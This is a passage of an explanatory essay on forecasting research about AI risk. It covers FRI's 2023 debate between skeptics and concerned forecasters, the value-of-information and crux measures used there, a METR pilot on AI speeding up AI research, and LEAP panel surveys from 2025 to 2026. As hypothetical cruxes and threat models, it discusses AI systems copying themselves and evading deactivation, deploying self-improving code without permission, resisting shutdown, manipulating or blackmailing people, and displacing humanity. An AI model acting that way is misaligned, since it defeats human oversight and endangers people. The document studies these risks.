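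Rosenberg and colleagues themselves judged how well the lists matched. A stricter test would have mixed real arguments with opponents' imitations and asked judges to tell them apart. By the end of May, both groups also had two months of forum posts to draw on, and repeating an argument takes less understanding than knowing how its defenders would answer an objection. FRI asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but did not directly ask whether they felt understood. Seven skeptics were satisfied and one was dissatisfied; among the concerned, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. A few people complained that their opponents had misread them or got facts wrong.

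The survey still suggests that the disagreement wasn't due to ignorance of the arguments. The skeptics had read the case for concern, questioned specialists about it and restated most of it accurately, but their estimate as a group stayed near one in a thousand.

### What the two groups expected over a longer period

Partway through the collaboration, a participant suggested asking about outcomes besides existential catastrophe, and FRI turned the idea into a survey. The two groups' median forecasts for 2100 were far apart on some outcomes and close on others.

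| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes human extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| People misuse AI and human well-being falls sharply | 2% | 4% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not in wide use | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody has developed powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

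Powerful AI, as defined earlier, performs better than humans at cognitive tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. A panel of American economists would decide whether it had arrived. The 90% and 88% forecasts that such AI will exist by 2100 come from the last row. The groups agreed about that, and the skeptics thought misuse was somewhat more likely to cause a serious fall in well-being than the concerned group did. Their forecasts of AI causing extinction without a human intending it differed by a factor of several hundred.

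Some of that disagreement is about whether AI would kill even the last survivors. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 32%. This 32-fold gap is still large, but it is far smaller than the more than hundredfold gap for existential catastrophe.

The groups came closest to agreeing when FRI extended the deadline by a thousand years. It asked when, if ever, AI would cause human extinction, the loss of half the human population, or average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The right-hand columns divide each forecast by the number of years in the period.

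| At least one bad outcome | Concerned | Skeptics | Concerned, points per year | Skeptics, points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% | | |

Rosenberg and colleagues summarize this as a 40% chance of a bad outcome for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, which is 100% minus the last row. Adding up the three periods instead gives 39% and 39.6%, because medians of separate answers do not have to sum to 100%. With either method, the two groups' totals are close, considering how far apart they were on this century.

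The concerned group expected the next 77 years to be very dangerous, but thought that if humanity got through them, it would probably be safe from AI for the following nine centuries. The skeptics expected a lower yearly risk that would last through the 2100s and then decline.

Despite this agreement, the skeptics were still more optimistic. Their median estimate of a 70% chance of avoiding every bad outcome was higher than the figure given by at least three quarters of the concerned group. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI as far ahead as 3023, and participants in both groups said how unsure they were. Stella, on the concerned side, called her forecast a very rough estimate. The common ground came from asking a different question, and the survey had no starting round, so the results do not show that either side had moved toward the other.

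Many of the skeptics considered their own risk estimates worryingly high. Gus regarded a 1% risk of extinction as high, and another skeptic thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### Would advanced AI have reasons to kill people?

Both groups expected powerful AI this century, so much of their disagreement about extinction had to be about what such AI would do. Skeptics argued that an AI could have any of a huge number of goals, and that killing everyone would serve few of them. Gus put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that some of his fellow skeptics would find that high. Blake compared AI's treatment of humans to humans' treatment of cockroaches. People kill the ones in their houses, but no society has tried to kill every cockroach on Earth. Other skeptics argued that violence and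 deception have drawbacks even for a capable AI, and that systems trained on human data would probably pick up human values.

The concerned group thought that comparisons with hatred or pest control missed the danger. Xander argued that an AI could cause extinction as a side effect, by using up the resources on the Earth's surface for some unrelated purpose. Stella worried that a system could imitate human behavior in training without sharing the mental processes behind it, and then act quite differently in an unfamiliar situation. She also saw a problem with keeping AI safe by restricting it, because someone would eventually build a system with an open-ended goal, and the restricted systems might be unable to stop it.

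Most skeptics accepted that AI systems could have dangerous goals but did not see why this would be likely, and they could not resolve the question by looking at existing systems.

### When AI would displace humans

The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Displacement meant AI having at least as much power over people as people had over other animals and plants in 2023. Some participants did not consider this a bad outcome, so the dates do not measure how dangerous they expected AI to be.

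This is the closest the project came to measuring forecasts of takeoff speed. The median skeptic thought powerful AI was 90% likely to arrive by 2100. If it does, and it displaces humans in 2450, the transition would take at least 350 years. The concerned group expected the whole process, including the development of powerful AI, to finish within about 22 years of the survey. FRI did not ask how long the transition would take, so these are inferences from the medians of different questions. The participant who gave the median answer to one question may not have given it to the other.

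The 405-year gap between the two dates should not be taken too literally either. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". If FRI ranked those answers after every date, the group's median is later than the median among skeptics who named a year. The contrast between a few decades and several centuries is probably more reliable than either date.

Several concerned participants expected a short transition because AI would speed up its own development. Xander described a loop in which AI automates research, which produces better AI, which automates more research. Teshi thought that AI far better than human experts would follow soon after human-level AI. They did not think AI would have to wait for robots, and Quentin argued that it could act through computer systems or through people it persuaded, bribed or blackmailed.

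Skeptics gave several reasons for a slow transition, some of them in three follow-up calls that FRI held to find out why they expected powerful AI by 2100 but human dominance for centuries afterward:

- An AI that can do 95% of cognitive work still leaves a long tail of important tasks to people. They mentioned self-driving cars, where the last difficult cases have held up progress.
- Physical skill may come much later than reasoning, and controlling resources in the physical world requires it.
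- Firms and governments might decide against deploying powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The 20.4% forecast in the survey reflects this.
- AI might remain a tool, more like the internet than like a rival species, or humans and AI might gradually merge, so that neither clearly displaces the other.

Speed also affects whether one AI could take control. Stella, though concerned about AI herself, thought the skeptics had a good point here. Most stories of AI wiping out humanity assume a system much smarter than every other agent, including other AIs. If progress is smooth, many systems of similar ability will exist at once, and those with an interest in the existing order might prevent any one of them from seizing military computers, a protection that a sudden jump would remove.

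The Forecasting Research Institute still listed the long gap that skeptics expected between powerful AI and AI dominance among its open questions, and wanted to know when they expected superintelligence. Two of the skeptics thought that AI systems could gain only so much from reading text, and said they would expect faster progress if the systems learned to train on sensory data in ways similar to humans.

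## What evidence each side said would change its mind

Participants in the 2023 project and FRI's staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and FRI turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. All but one had a deadline of about 2030. Participants spent roughly ten minutes on each of 33 questions and an hour on each of the other four.

For each question, participants estimated the probability of an event and the probability of existential catastrophe if it happened. FRI calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen. The project therefore treated growth and faster AI research mainly as possible events, and measured how much they would change a forecast of catastrophe.

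### How much one answer would move one forecaster

An answer is worth little to a forecaster who is already nearly sure of it, or whose forecast would be the same either way. Value of information (VOI) takes account of both. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one forecast is from another. If a forecaster moves from an old probability p to a new probability q, the divergence is

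KL(q‖p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This has a practical meaning. A logarithmic scoring rule gives forecasters the logarithm of the probability that they had put on what actually happened. If q is a forecaster's honest view, KL(q‖p) is the improvement in score that she expects from reporting q instead of p. VOI is the average improvement over the two possible answers to the crux C, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

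VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U given C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U given not C)‖P(U)).

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster called Alice, who gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her forecast of catastrophe rises to 28%; if not, it falls to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the first change has a divergence of 0.00797 and the second 0.00267. Her VOI is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

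FRI compared the crux's VOI with that of a perfect crystal ball, which would tell Alice for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The crystal ball's VOI for her would be 0.217, and the crux's is about 2% of that. This was a high score for the project, even though the answer to the crux would move Alice's forecast by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between two questions. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* suggests using it to help people find out what they think by checking which of their beliefs depend on each other.

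### Why a forecaster near zero must expect to stay there

The crystal ball has a much lower VOI for a skeptic. Its VOI is 0.24 for someone who gives catastrophe a 25% chance but only 0.0034 for someone who gives it 0.1%, because it would almost certainly confirm what the skeptic already believes. FRI therefore reported each VOI both in absolute terms and as a percentage of that person's maximum.

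A skeptic's conditional forecasts must average out to her present one, which also limits how far she can expect to move without contradicting herself. If she is at 0.1%, she can give at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. She can give at most a 0.5% chance of reaching 20%, the concerned group's final median.

On a call partway through the project, one skeptic guessed that events over the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They realized this meant the forecast might already be too low, and raised it tenfold, though it remained below one in a million.

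The skeptics' low VOI is thus partly a result of their starting probabilities, and does not show that they were unusually closed to evidence. A concerned forecaster who was 99.9% sure of catastrophe would also struggle to name an event that was likely to change her mind.

### Forecasts of growth and of AI that improves AI

Only the question about transformative growth had a later deadline. FRI asked whether, in some year up to 2070, world output would be more than 15% above the highest level of any earlier year, so that a rebound from a slump would not count. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics. The two groups' forecasts did not overlap, with concerned participants ranging from 15% to 75% and skeptics from 0.1% to 11.2%. The medians were 3.6 apart in log-odds, a large gap but smaller than the gap of more than 5 on existential catastrophe.

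The table lists this question with others about AI progress and growth. The last two columns give the median share of the maximum value of information (VOI), which measures how much participants would learn about existential catastrophe from each answer.

| Event | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | VOI, concerned | VOI, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output grows more than 15% in some year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 8.93% | 0.02% |
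| AI, without being asked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% | 0.40% | 0.03% |
| The computing needed for a top benchmark score falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | 0.48% | 0.00% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0.00% |
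| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Transformative growth was by far the most informative question for the concerned group. To test whether this was due to chance, FRI repeatedly drew new groups of eleven from the original eleven, with some people counted more than once. Growth was more informative than nearly every other question in every draw. Transformative growth would also have raised the skeptics' median forecast from 0.1% to 0.5%, but they thought it so unlikely that they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

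But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 said it would make existential catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. The concerned group split six to five, with the majority taking growth as a good sign. Stella thought it would mean humanity had learned to control very productive AI systems. Xander reasoned that if people had survived a year of such growth, AI beyond human level had probably arrived without killing them. Hank, a skeptic, worried that the whole world would by then share the same AI-made technology and be more exposed if something went wrong.

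FRI's definition favored the hopeful reading because it excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. If AI had seized factories and doubled their output, for example, that output would not have counted. But the split still matters for debates about AI acceleration, because two people could agree about how fast the economy will grow and draw opposite conclusions about the danger.

The two questions closest to takeoff set very high thresholds. The first required an AI to write better AI-writing software on its own initiative and deploy it without permission. Almost everyone agreed that this would be a bad sign. A company whose engineers told an AI to write all of its code would not qualify. The second required the computing needed for a leading result to fall 100-fold in one month, whereas the 44-fold reduction for AlexNet took seven years. Participants in both groups tended to see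 such a sudden drop as evidence that AI had begun to improve itself.

Faster US economic growth would not change the mind of the median member of either group, because more than half of each group did not consider it relevant. Some saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk, and others did not find 4% growth surprising, since the US economy had grown faster than that during the internet boom of the late 1990s. A higher threshold might have been more useful. Economists could answer a question about growth by 2030, but growth of 4% would be little evidence of whether AI had caused it.

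Poor wording probably weakened other questions too. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important to AI risk, yet the median member of each would have learned nothing from four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it. Ume, on the concerned side, thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce. Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to contain one.

### Which answers would bring the two sides closer

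An answer can move two people a long way and leave them just as far apart. FRI measured this with the value of discrimination (VOD), which compares a pair's present disagreement with the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer. If Alice's forecast is a and Bob's is b, their disagreement D is KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a). For a yes-or-no event this simplifies to

D = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b),

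with the log-odds here taken to base 10. The measure thus multiplies the gap in probability by the gap in log-odds. VOD is then

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C + P(not C) × D if not C].

Alice and Bob may also disagree about P(C), so FRI combined their estimates by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A crux with a positive VOD is "convergent", and one with a negative VOD is "divergent".

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts the chance of an AI disaster at 60% whether or not it does. Bob puts the chances of AGI and disaster at 1% each, but would raise his disaster estimate to 60% if AGI arrived. Their disagreement about disaster is now 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.53 if it did not. Their odds on AGI, 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, combine to even odds, so their expected disagreement after learning whether it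 arrives is half of 1.53. The VOD is the expected reduction in disagreement, which is about 0.52, or some 40% of the current level.

No real crux came near this. FRI calculated the VOD of every question for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The best question due by 2030 was whether ARC Evals or a similar project would conclude by the end of that year that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation when operating in the wild. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The concerned group's median forecast was 25% and the skeptics' was 1%. One of two versions of this question was the most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The next best question, about AI writing better AI, ranked first for seven pairs.

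The pair with the median result was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group.

| Probability of existential catastrophe | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find all three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which combine to about 22%. Weighted by these probabilities, their disagreement should shrink by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, which is 5.35% less. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, so the expected narrowing is about 1 point rather than 1.2. Either figure is small for the best crux found in two months of searching.

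If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would move further apart, because Yael would react much more strongly. They would come closer only if years went by without such a finding and Yael became less worried. The group medians follow a similar pattern. The concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 22.78% if evaluators found nothing. The skeptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found all three abilities, but the skeptics gave that only a 1% chance.

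Some participants would have interpreted the finding differently. James, a skeptic, pointed out that models might only barely have the three abilities, that the question did not require any AI to be loose in the world, and that a positive result would prompt more work on safety. Zoe, from the concerned group, would have been slightly reassured to see evaluators doing their job so well. Riley was unsure whether better policy would outweigh the shorter time left to prepare.

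Even good cruxes can be expected to produce little convergence. If Blake and Yael agreed on the chance of the finding, each of their forecasts would have to stay the same on average, so the average gap between them could not shrink. If one answer brought them closer, the other would have to push them apart. They can expect to converge only because they also disagree about how likely the finding is. Yael's estimate of that chance is higher than the pair's combined estimate, so by the combined estimate Yael will probably end up less worried.

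The same reasoning helps explain why transformative growth was a divergent crux, with a median VOD of −5.34% of the maximum, even though the groups disagreed sharply about it. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of transformative growth at 43%, and would lower her catastrophe estimate to 20% if the growth came. To be consistent, she must raise it to about 29% if the growth does not come. Suppose also that a skeptic puts catastrophe at 0.1% and growth at 2%. Their combined estimate of the chance of growth is 11%, so growth probably will not come and she will probably become more worried. The expected gap between their catastrophe estimates therefore widens from 24.9 points to nearly 28. If she instead thought growth would make catastrophe more likely, the expected gap would narrow.

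FRI also calculated how much each side expected the other to learn. For the skeptics, it kept their stated reactions to each event but used the concerned group's estimates of how likely the event was. This made the median VOI for skeptics about 120 times as high for the evaluators' question and about 33 times as high for transformative growth. The concerned group therefore expected the skeptics to learn more from these questions than the skeptics themselves did. The two sides could bet on these questions, which is harder to do with extinction by 2100.

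### Whose change of mind would count

Among the questions due by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

The skeptics cared most about whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament, when asked again in 2030, would give AI extinction at least a 5% chance. They put the probability of this at 5%, and their own median estimate would rise to 1% if it happened. For the concerned group, FRI asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, would say their estimate of the risk had halved. The concerned group gave this a 20% chance. Their median estimate would fall to 6% if it happened and remain at about 32% if it didn't.

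Each side gave less weight to the other's authorities than to its own. A change of mind among superforecasters had a value of 1.15% of the maximum for the median skeptic and 0.43% for the median concerned participant. A change of mind among alignment researchers had a value of 2.43% for the median concerned participant and zero for the median skeptic. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not have changed their forecasts at all. Gus said that these researchers seemed to think very differently, and that any update would depend on why they had changed their minds. The gap between the two groups made the question about alignment researchers the most divergent of all, with a VOD of −10.33%.

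Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that if people whose judgment they trusted had changed their minds by 2030, strong new evidence must have appeared, and doubt that they meant to follow their peers blindly. This makes the answers reasonable, but it also makes the questions poor cruxes, because a skeptic who says other superforecasters would sway her has told us whom she trusts to weigh the evidence but not what that evidence might be.

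On other questions the groups wanted to know different things, so an answer that settled one group's main doubt would often not have changed the other's mind. Four of the concerned group's top five questions were about alignment researchers' views, solutions to the alignment problem, or evidence of misaligned abilities; the fifth was whether major powers would go to war. The skeptics were more interested in whether a technology capable of killing everyone would exist, and whether an AI would seek power harmfully, for instance by influencing an election on its own initiative.

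Participants found better personal cruxes than the group results suggest. When FRI took each person's single most informative question, the median share of the maximum was 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics. But the questions differed from person to person, which helps explain why none stood out as the crux of the whole dispute.

### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In the 2023 questions, faster AI research mattered mainly as evidence about the risk of catastrophe. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and FRI asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters directly whether automating AI research would at least triple the rate of progress.

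To make this measurable, they used effective compute, which combines the computing power that goes into a model with improvements in the methods for using it. Suppose a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and better algorithms also let developers reach a given performance with half the computing power previously needed. The new model then has four times the effective compute. This means the old model's developers would have needed four times their computing power to match the new one, if they used the algorithms of their own day and had about three months to adapt them.

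METR defined a threefold acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Because growth is multiplicative, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year in the earlier period, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year in the later one, rather than thirtyfold.

It is hard to say when two very different models have "the same performance". Researchers have often used a model's skill at predicting text, but that measure misses gains from later training, such as training models to reason through problems. The pilot instead used a hypothetical panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value. METR still saw signs that participants had understood the terms differently.

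The median forecast for a threefold acceleration was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups thought that a sharp speed-up in physical computing power was unlikely and that improvements after a model's initial training were the most likely source of acceleration.

METR then asked them to suppose that tests showed AI doing better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts then gave 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, or by about 85% in log-odds, mostly because the superforecasters rose 10 points while the experts rose 0.5. For comparison, the best crux due by 2030 in the 2023 project was expected to remove about 5% of a pair's disagreement about catastrophe. The comparison is inexact, because the 5% averages over both possible answers to the crux while the 85% assumes one, but it suggests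 that people can find common ground on the speed of AI research more easily than on its dangers.

One possible reason the experts didn't move is that they already expected AI to master month-long projects, so supposing it would add little. Another is that they may think such projects still fall far short of a researcher's whole job. Their response to a different condition fits the second explanation. The expert group thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more doubtful, perhaps because this condition also relied on other people's judgment.

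Neither group would have learned much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected this by 2027. One superforecaster or expert also worried that developers would train their systems specifically for the benchmark and get high scores without broader skill.

The two groups agreed about acceleration but not about its effects. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions, which did not close the gap.

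In their explanations, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI, and they thought physical limits and human intervention would hold back its effects. The 2023 skeptics had similarly expected a long delay between powerful AI and major changes in the world.

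The study had 18 participants, and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so recruiting a few different people could have changed these medians a lot. METR also warns that its eight experts do not represent AI experts in general.

### Why agreement under a supposition is not persuasion

METR calls the pilot a survey and describes no debate between the two groups, so the superforecasters' 18% is not a sign that anyone had persuaded them. A superforecaster who gives a threefold acceleration an 8% chance overall, and an 18% chance if AI beats people at month-long projects, holds both views at once. She will move toward the experts only if AI does beat people at those projects.

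If she gives that a 30% chance, then to be consistent she must expect her forecast to fall from 8% to 3.7% if it does not happen. An expert with the median answers and the same 30% would fall only from 20% to 19.8%. The gap between them would therefore widen from 12 points to 16 if it did not happen, and narrow to 2.5 if it did. Working through this case shows the two where they disagree, but they should expect the gap to stay at 12 points on average.

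It is also uncertain whether people would react as they say they would. During the 2023 project, concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would not change their forecasts much, but three of them lowered their forecasts because of the policy response that spring. A vague sense that governments were starting to take AI seriously may have affected them more than any single law would have, or people may just find it hard to predict their own reactions.

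FRI also asked participants two of its questions twice, once for a quick answer and once for an hour's work, with slightly different wording. The concerned group's median chance that evaluators would find the dangerous abilities was 40% in the quick version and 25% in the longer one. The other question was how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI had caused two disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. The concerned group's median was 37% in the quick version, well above its starting point, and 17% in the longer one, well below it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Because the medians shifted this much between versions, differences of a percentage point or two between cruxes mean little.

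Forecasters can imagine different events when they read the same question. If they are asked to suppose that an AI has resisted shutdown, a worried forecaster may picture it defying a government, while a skeptic may picture a harmless program that technically meets the definition. Their conditional forecasts will differ even if they would react the same way to the same event.

The best way to test whether forecasters would change their minds as they say is to record their stated reactions, wait for the evidence, and ask again. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this on a different subject. A company called Active Site ran a randomized trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work in biology, and forecasters recorded in advance how its results would change their estimates of biological risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*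 reports that their forecasts fell within a notably narrower range after they learned the results. They had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so the trial may not fully explain the narrowing. Still, they received real evidence between the two rounds, which participants in the 2023 project mostly lacked.

Rosenberg and colleagues hope to learn in 2030 which side made the better short-run forecasts. As of late 2026, the conditions about technical skill look closer to being met than those about the economy. AI systems have already reached Olympiad gold in mathematics, and many participants in the METR pilot expected them to outperform the best people on day-long research tasks by 2027. Growth above 15% would still require the world economy to expand about five times as fast as it has in recent decades. Progress on the evaluators' question is harder to judge, because a positive answer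 requires a formal finding that covers all three abilities at once. If the finding were partial or disputed, James could say that the models had only barely managed it, while Yael could take it as a warning.

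## Repeated surveys of one panel, 2025 to 2026

Since June 2025, FRI has sent questions about AI roughly once a month to the same large group of people, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It calls each round of questions a wave. Answers to repeated questions show how much people change their forecasts without an organized debate, a comparison the 2023 project lacked.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions. Each wave typically has five or six questions. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the early surveys, compared with 44 for the median expert and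 29 for the median member of the public. FRI pays everyone for taking part and adds prizes for accuracy and for good written explanations.

Murphy and colleagues describe a series of individual surveys in which panelists did not exchange arguments. However, FRI publishes the results, and it released those of the first three waves in November 2025, so panelists could look up how others had answered before facing the same question again.

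### The question that FRI asked twice

In the summer of 2025, FRI asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Panelists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by importance. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10. Each panelist divided 100% among the levels, and the weighted average was their expected level. Someone who gave 50% to level 7 and 50% to level 8 would have an expected level of 7.5.

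The question concerns the size of AI's effects by a fixed date, so it is closer to AI acceleration than to catastrophe. But it does not cover how fast AI research or the economy will grow, and someone who expects AI to do enormous harm could choose as high a level as someone who expects enormous benefits.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the question again in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of answers from the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, and also reports how the public's answers changed.

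| Expected level of AI's impact by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Gap between experts and superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, because the superforecasters' forecasts rose about twice as far as the experts' did. In the 2023 project, eight weeks of argument narrowed the gap on existential catastrophe by about 8% in log-odds. The two results measure different things, though, and LEAP's groups started only about a third of a level apart.

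About 74% of the 264 panelists stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% moved up by more than a level, and 11% moved down by more than a level. One level is a wide margin, since a panelist could go from expecting AI to have an effect like the credit card's to expecting one like electricity's and still count among the 74%.

The levels that panelists considered most likely changed more noticeably. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters was "technology of the decade" in 2025, with 38%, and "technology of the century" in 2026, with 43%. Small revisions may explain part of this change, since someone almost evenly split between two levels needs to move only a few percentage points to switch.

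### What could have moved the answers

The forecasts rose, although the passage of nine months should have lowered them slightly, because the deadline stayed at 2040 and AI had less time left to change society. The most obvious explanation is that new AI models did better over those months than most panelists had predicted. But members of the public hardly changed their forecasts over the same period. They may follow test results less closely, or doubt that the results matter much outside the laboratory.

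In September 2025, between the two waves, FRI published the first accuracy results from the 2022 tournament, which showed that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than experts had. Those results may well have given superforecasters who care about their record another reason to raise their other AI forecasts. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would explain why superforecasters' forecasts rose further than experts' did.

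The comparison includes only people who answered both times, so dropouts cannot have caused the rise, but they may make it less representative of the original panel. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by another 4% before the third. If the experts who stayed follow AI more closely than those who left, the full panel might have shown a smaller rise.

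Some of the movement is probably regression to the mean. People who give an unusually high or low answer the first time tend to give one closer to the average the next time, because extreme answers are partly due to chance. This could account for many of the large changes in both directions. It does not easily explain why a whole group's average rose, since FRI did not select people for having given low answers in 2025.

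Chance could explain some of the narrowing between the groups. If about a quarter of people moved by more than one level, individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 levels. If 50 of the 264 people were superforecasters and both groups had the same underlying tendency to rise, their average changes would still differ by 0.19 levels or more about one time in six. There is good evidence that both groups raised their forecasts, because each rise is about three times its standard error, but the evidence that they converged is weaker.

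LEAP is the closest thing so far to a group that answers the same question twice without debating it. Its panelists still changed their answers, so a modest shift during an organized debate does not by itself show that the debate persuaded anyone. This conclusion rests on a single question, which FRI described as the first it had repeated. FRI reported no other repeated questions in its posts on the next two waves, the later of which ended on 7 July 2026.

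### How soon each group expects advanced AI

FRI asked the groups other questions about AI progress in Wave 4 (20 November to 20 December 2025) and Wave 8. The table gives their median forecasts, with blanks where FRI's posts report none.

| Forecast | Wave | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which most panelists will agree that AGI exists | 8 | 2050 | 2047 | |
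| Year in which AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 8 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 8 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centers, end of 2030 | 4 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Year in which three companies with at most five employees are worth $10 billion each | 4 | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |

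FRI defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labor. The dates in the table assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. An expert who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. The experts were very unsure of the date, with median 25% and 75% points of 2039 and 2065.

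The task lengths come from METR, which measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. When Wave 8 opened, the best AI system could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's model Mythos, which reached three hours and six minutes. The median expert's forecast for the end of the year was only 18 minutes longer. Going from Mythos's result to eight hours would take fewer than one and a half doublings, so the experts' date of 2030 looks cautious.

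The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) designed Wave 4 around the idea that AI could accelerate its own development. The median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

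A commenter on that post thought the jump was smaller than it looked. The set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three. A score on so few problems is a crude measure of research ability, though the forecasters' mistake was in the same direction as those of 2022. Forecasters also disagreed within the groups. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, well above the median expert's forecast.

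The other Wave 4 questions in the table concern possible causes or results of faster AI research, and forecasters could give similar answers to them for opposite reasons. In their written explanations, some panelists attributed the data-center boom to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to earn companies far more revenue without more staff. The METR pilot's question about a threefold acceleration is a more direct measure of people's views on the speed of research.

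In the early waves, experts tended to predict more progress than superforecasters where the two groups differed. By spring 2026, superforecasters had the earlier median on both AGI and eight-hour tasks. Their AGI median was three years earlier, a small gap compared with the 26 years between the experts' 25% and 75% dates. In 2022, by contrast, superforecasters expected "advanced AI" 14 years later than experts did.

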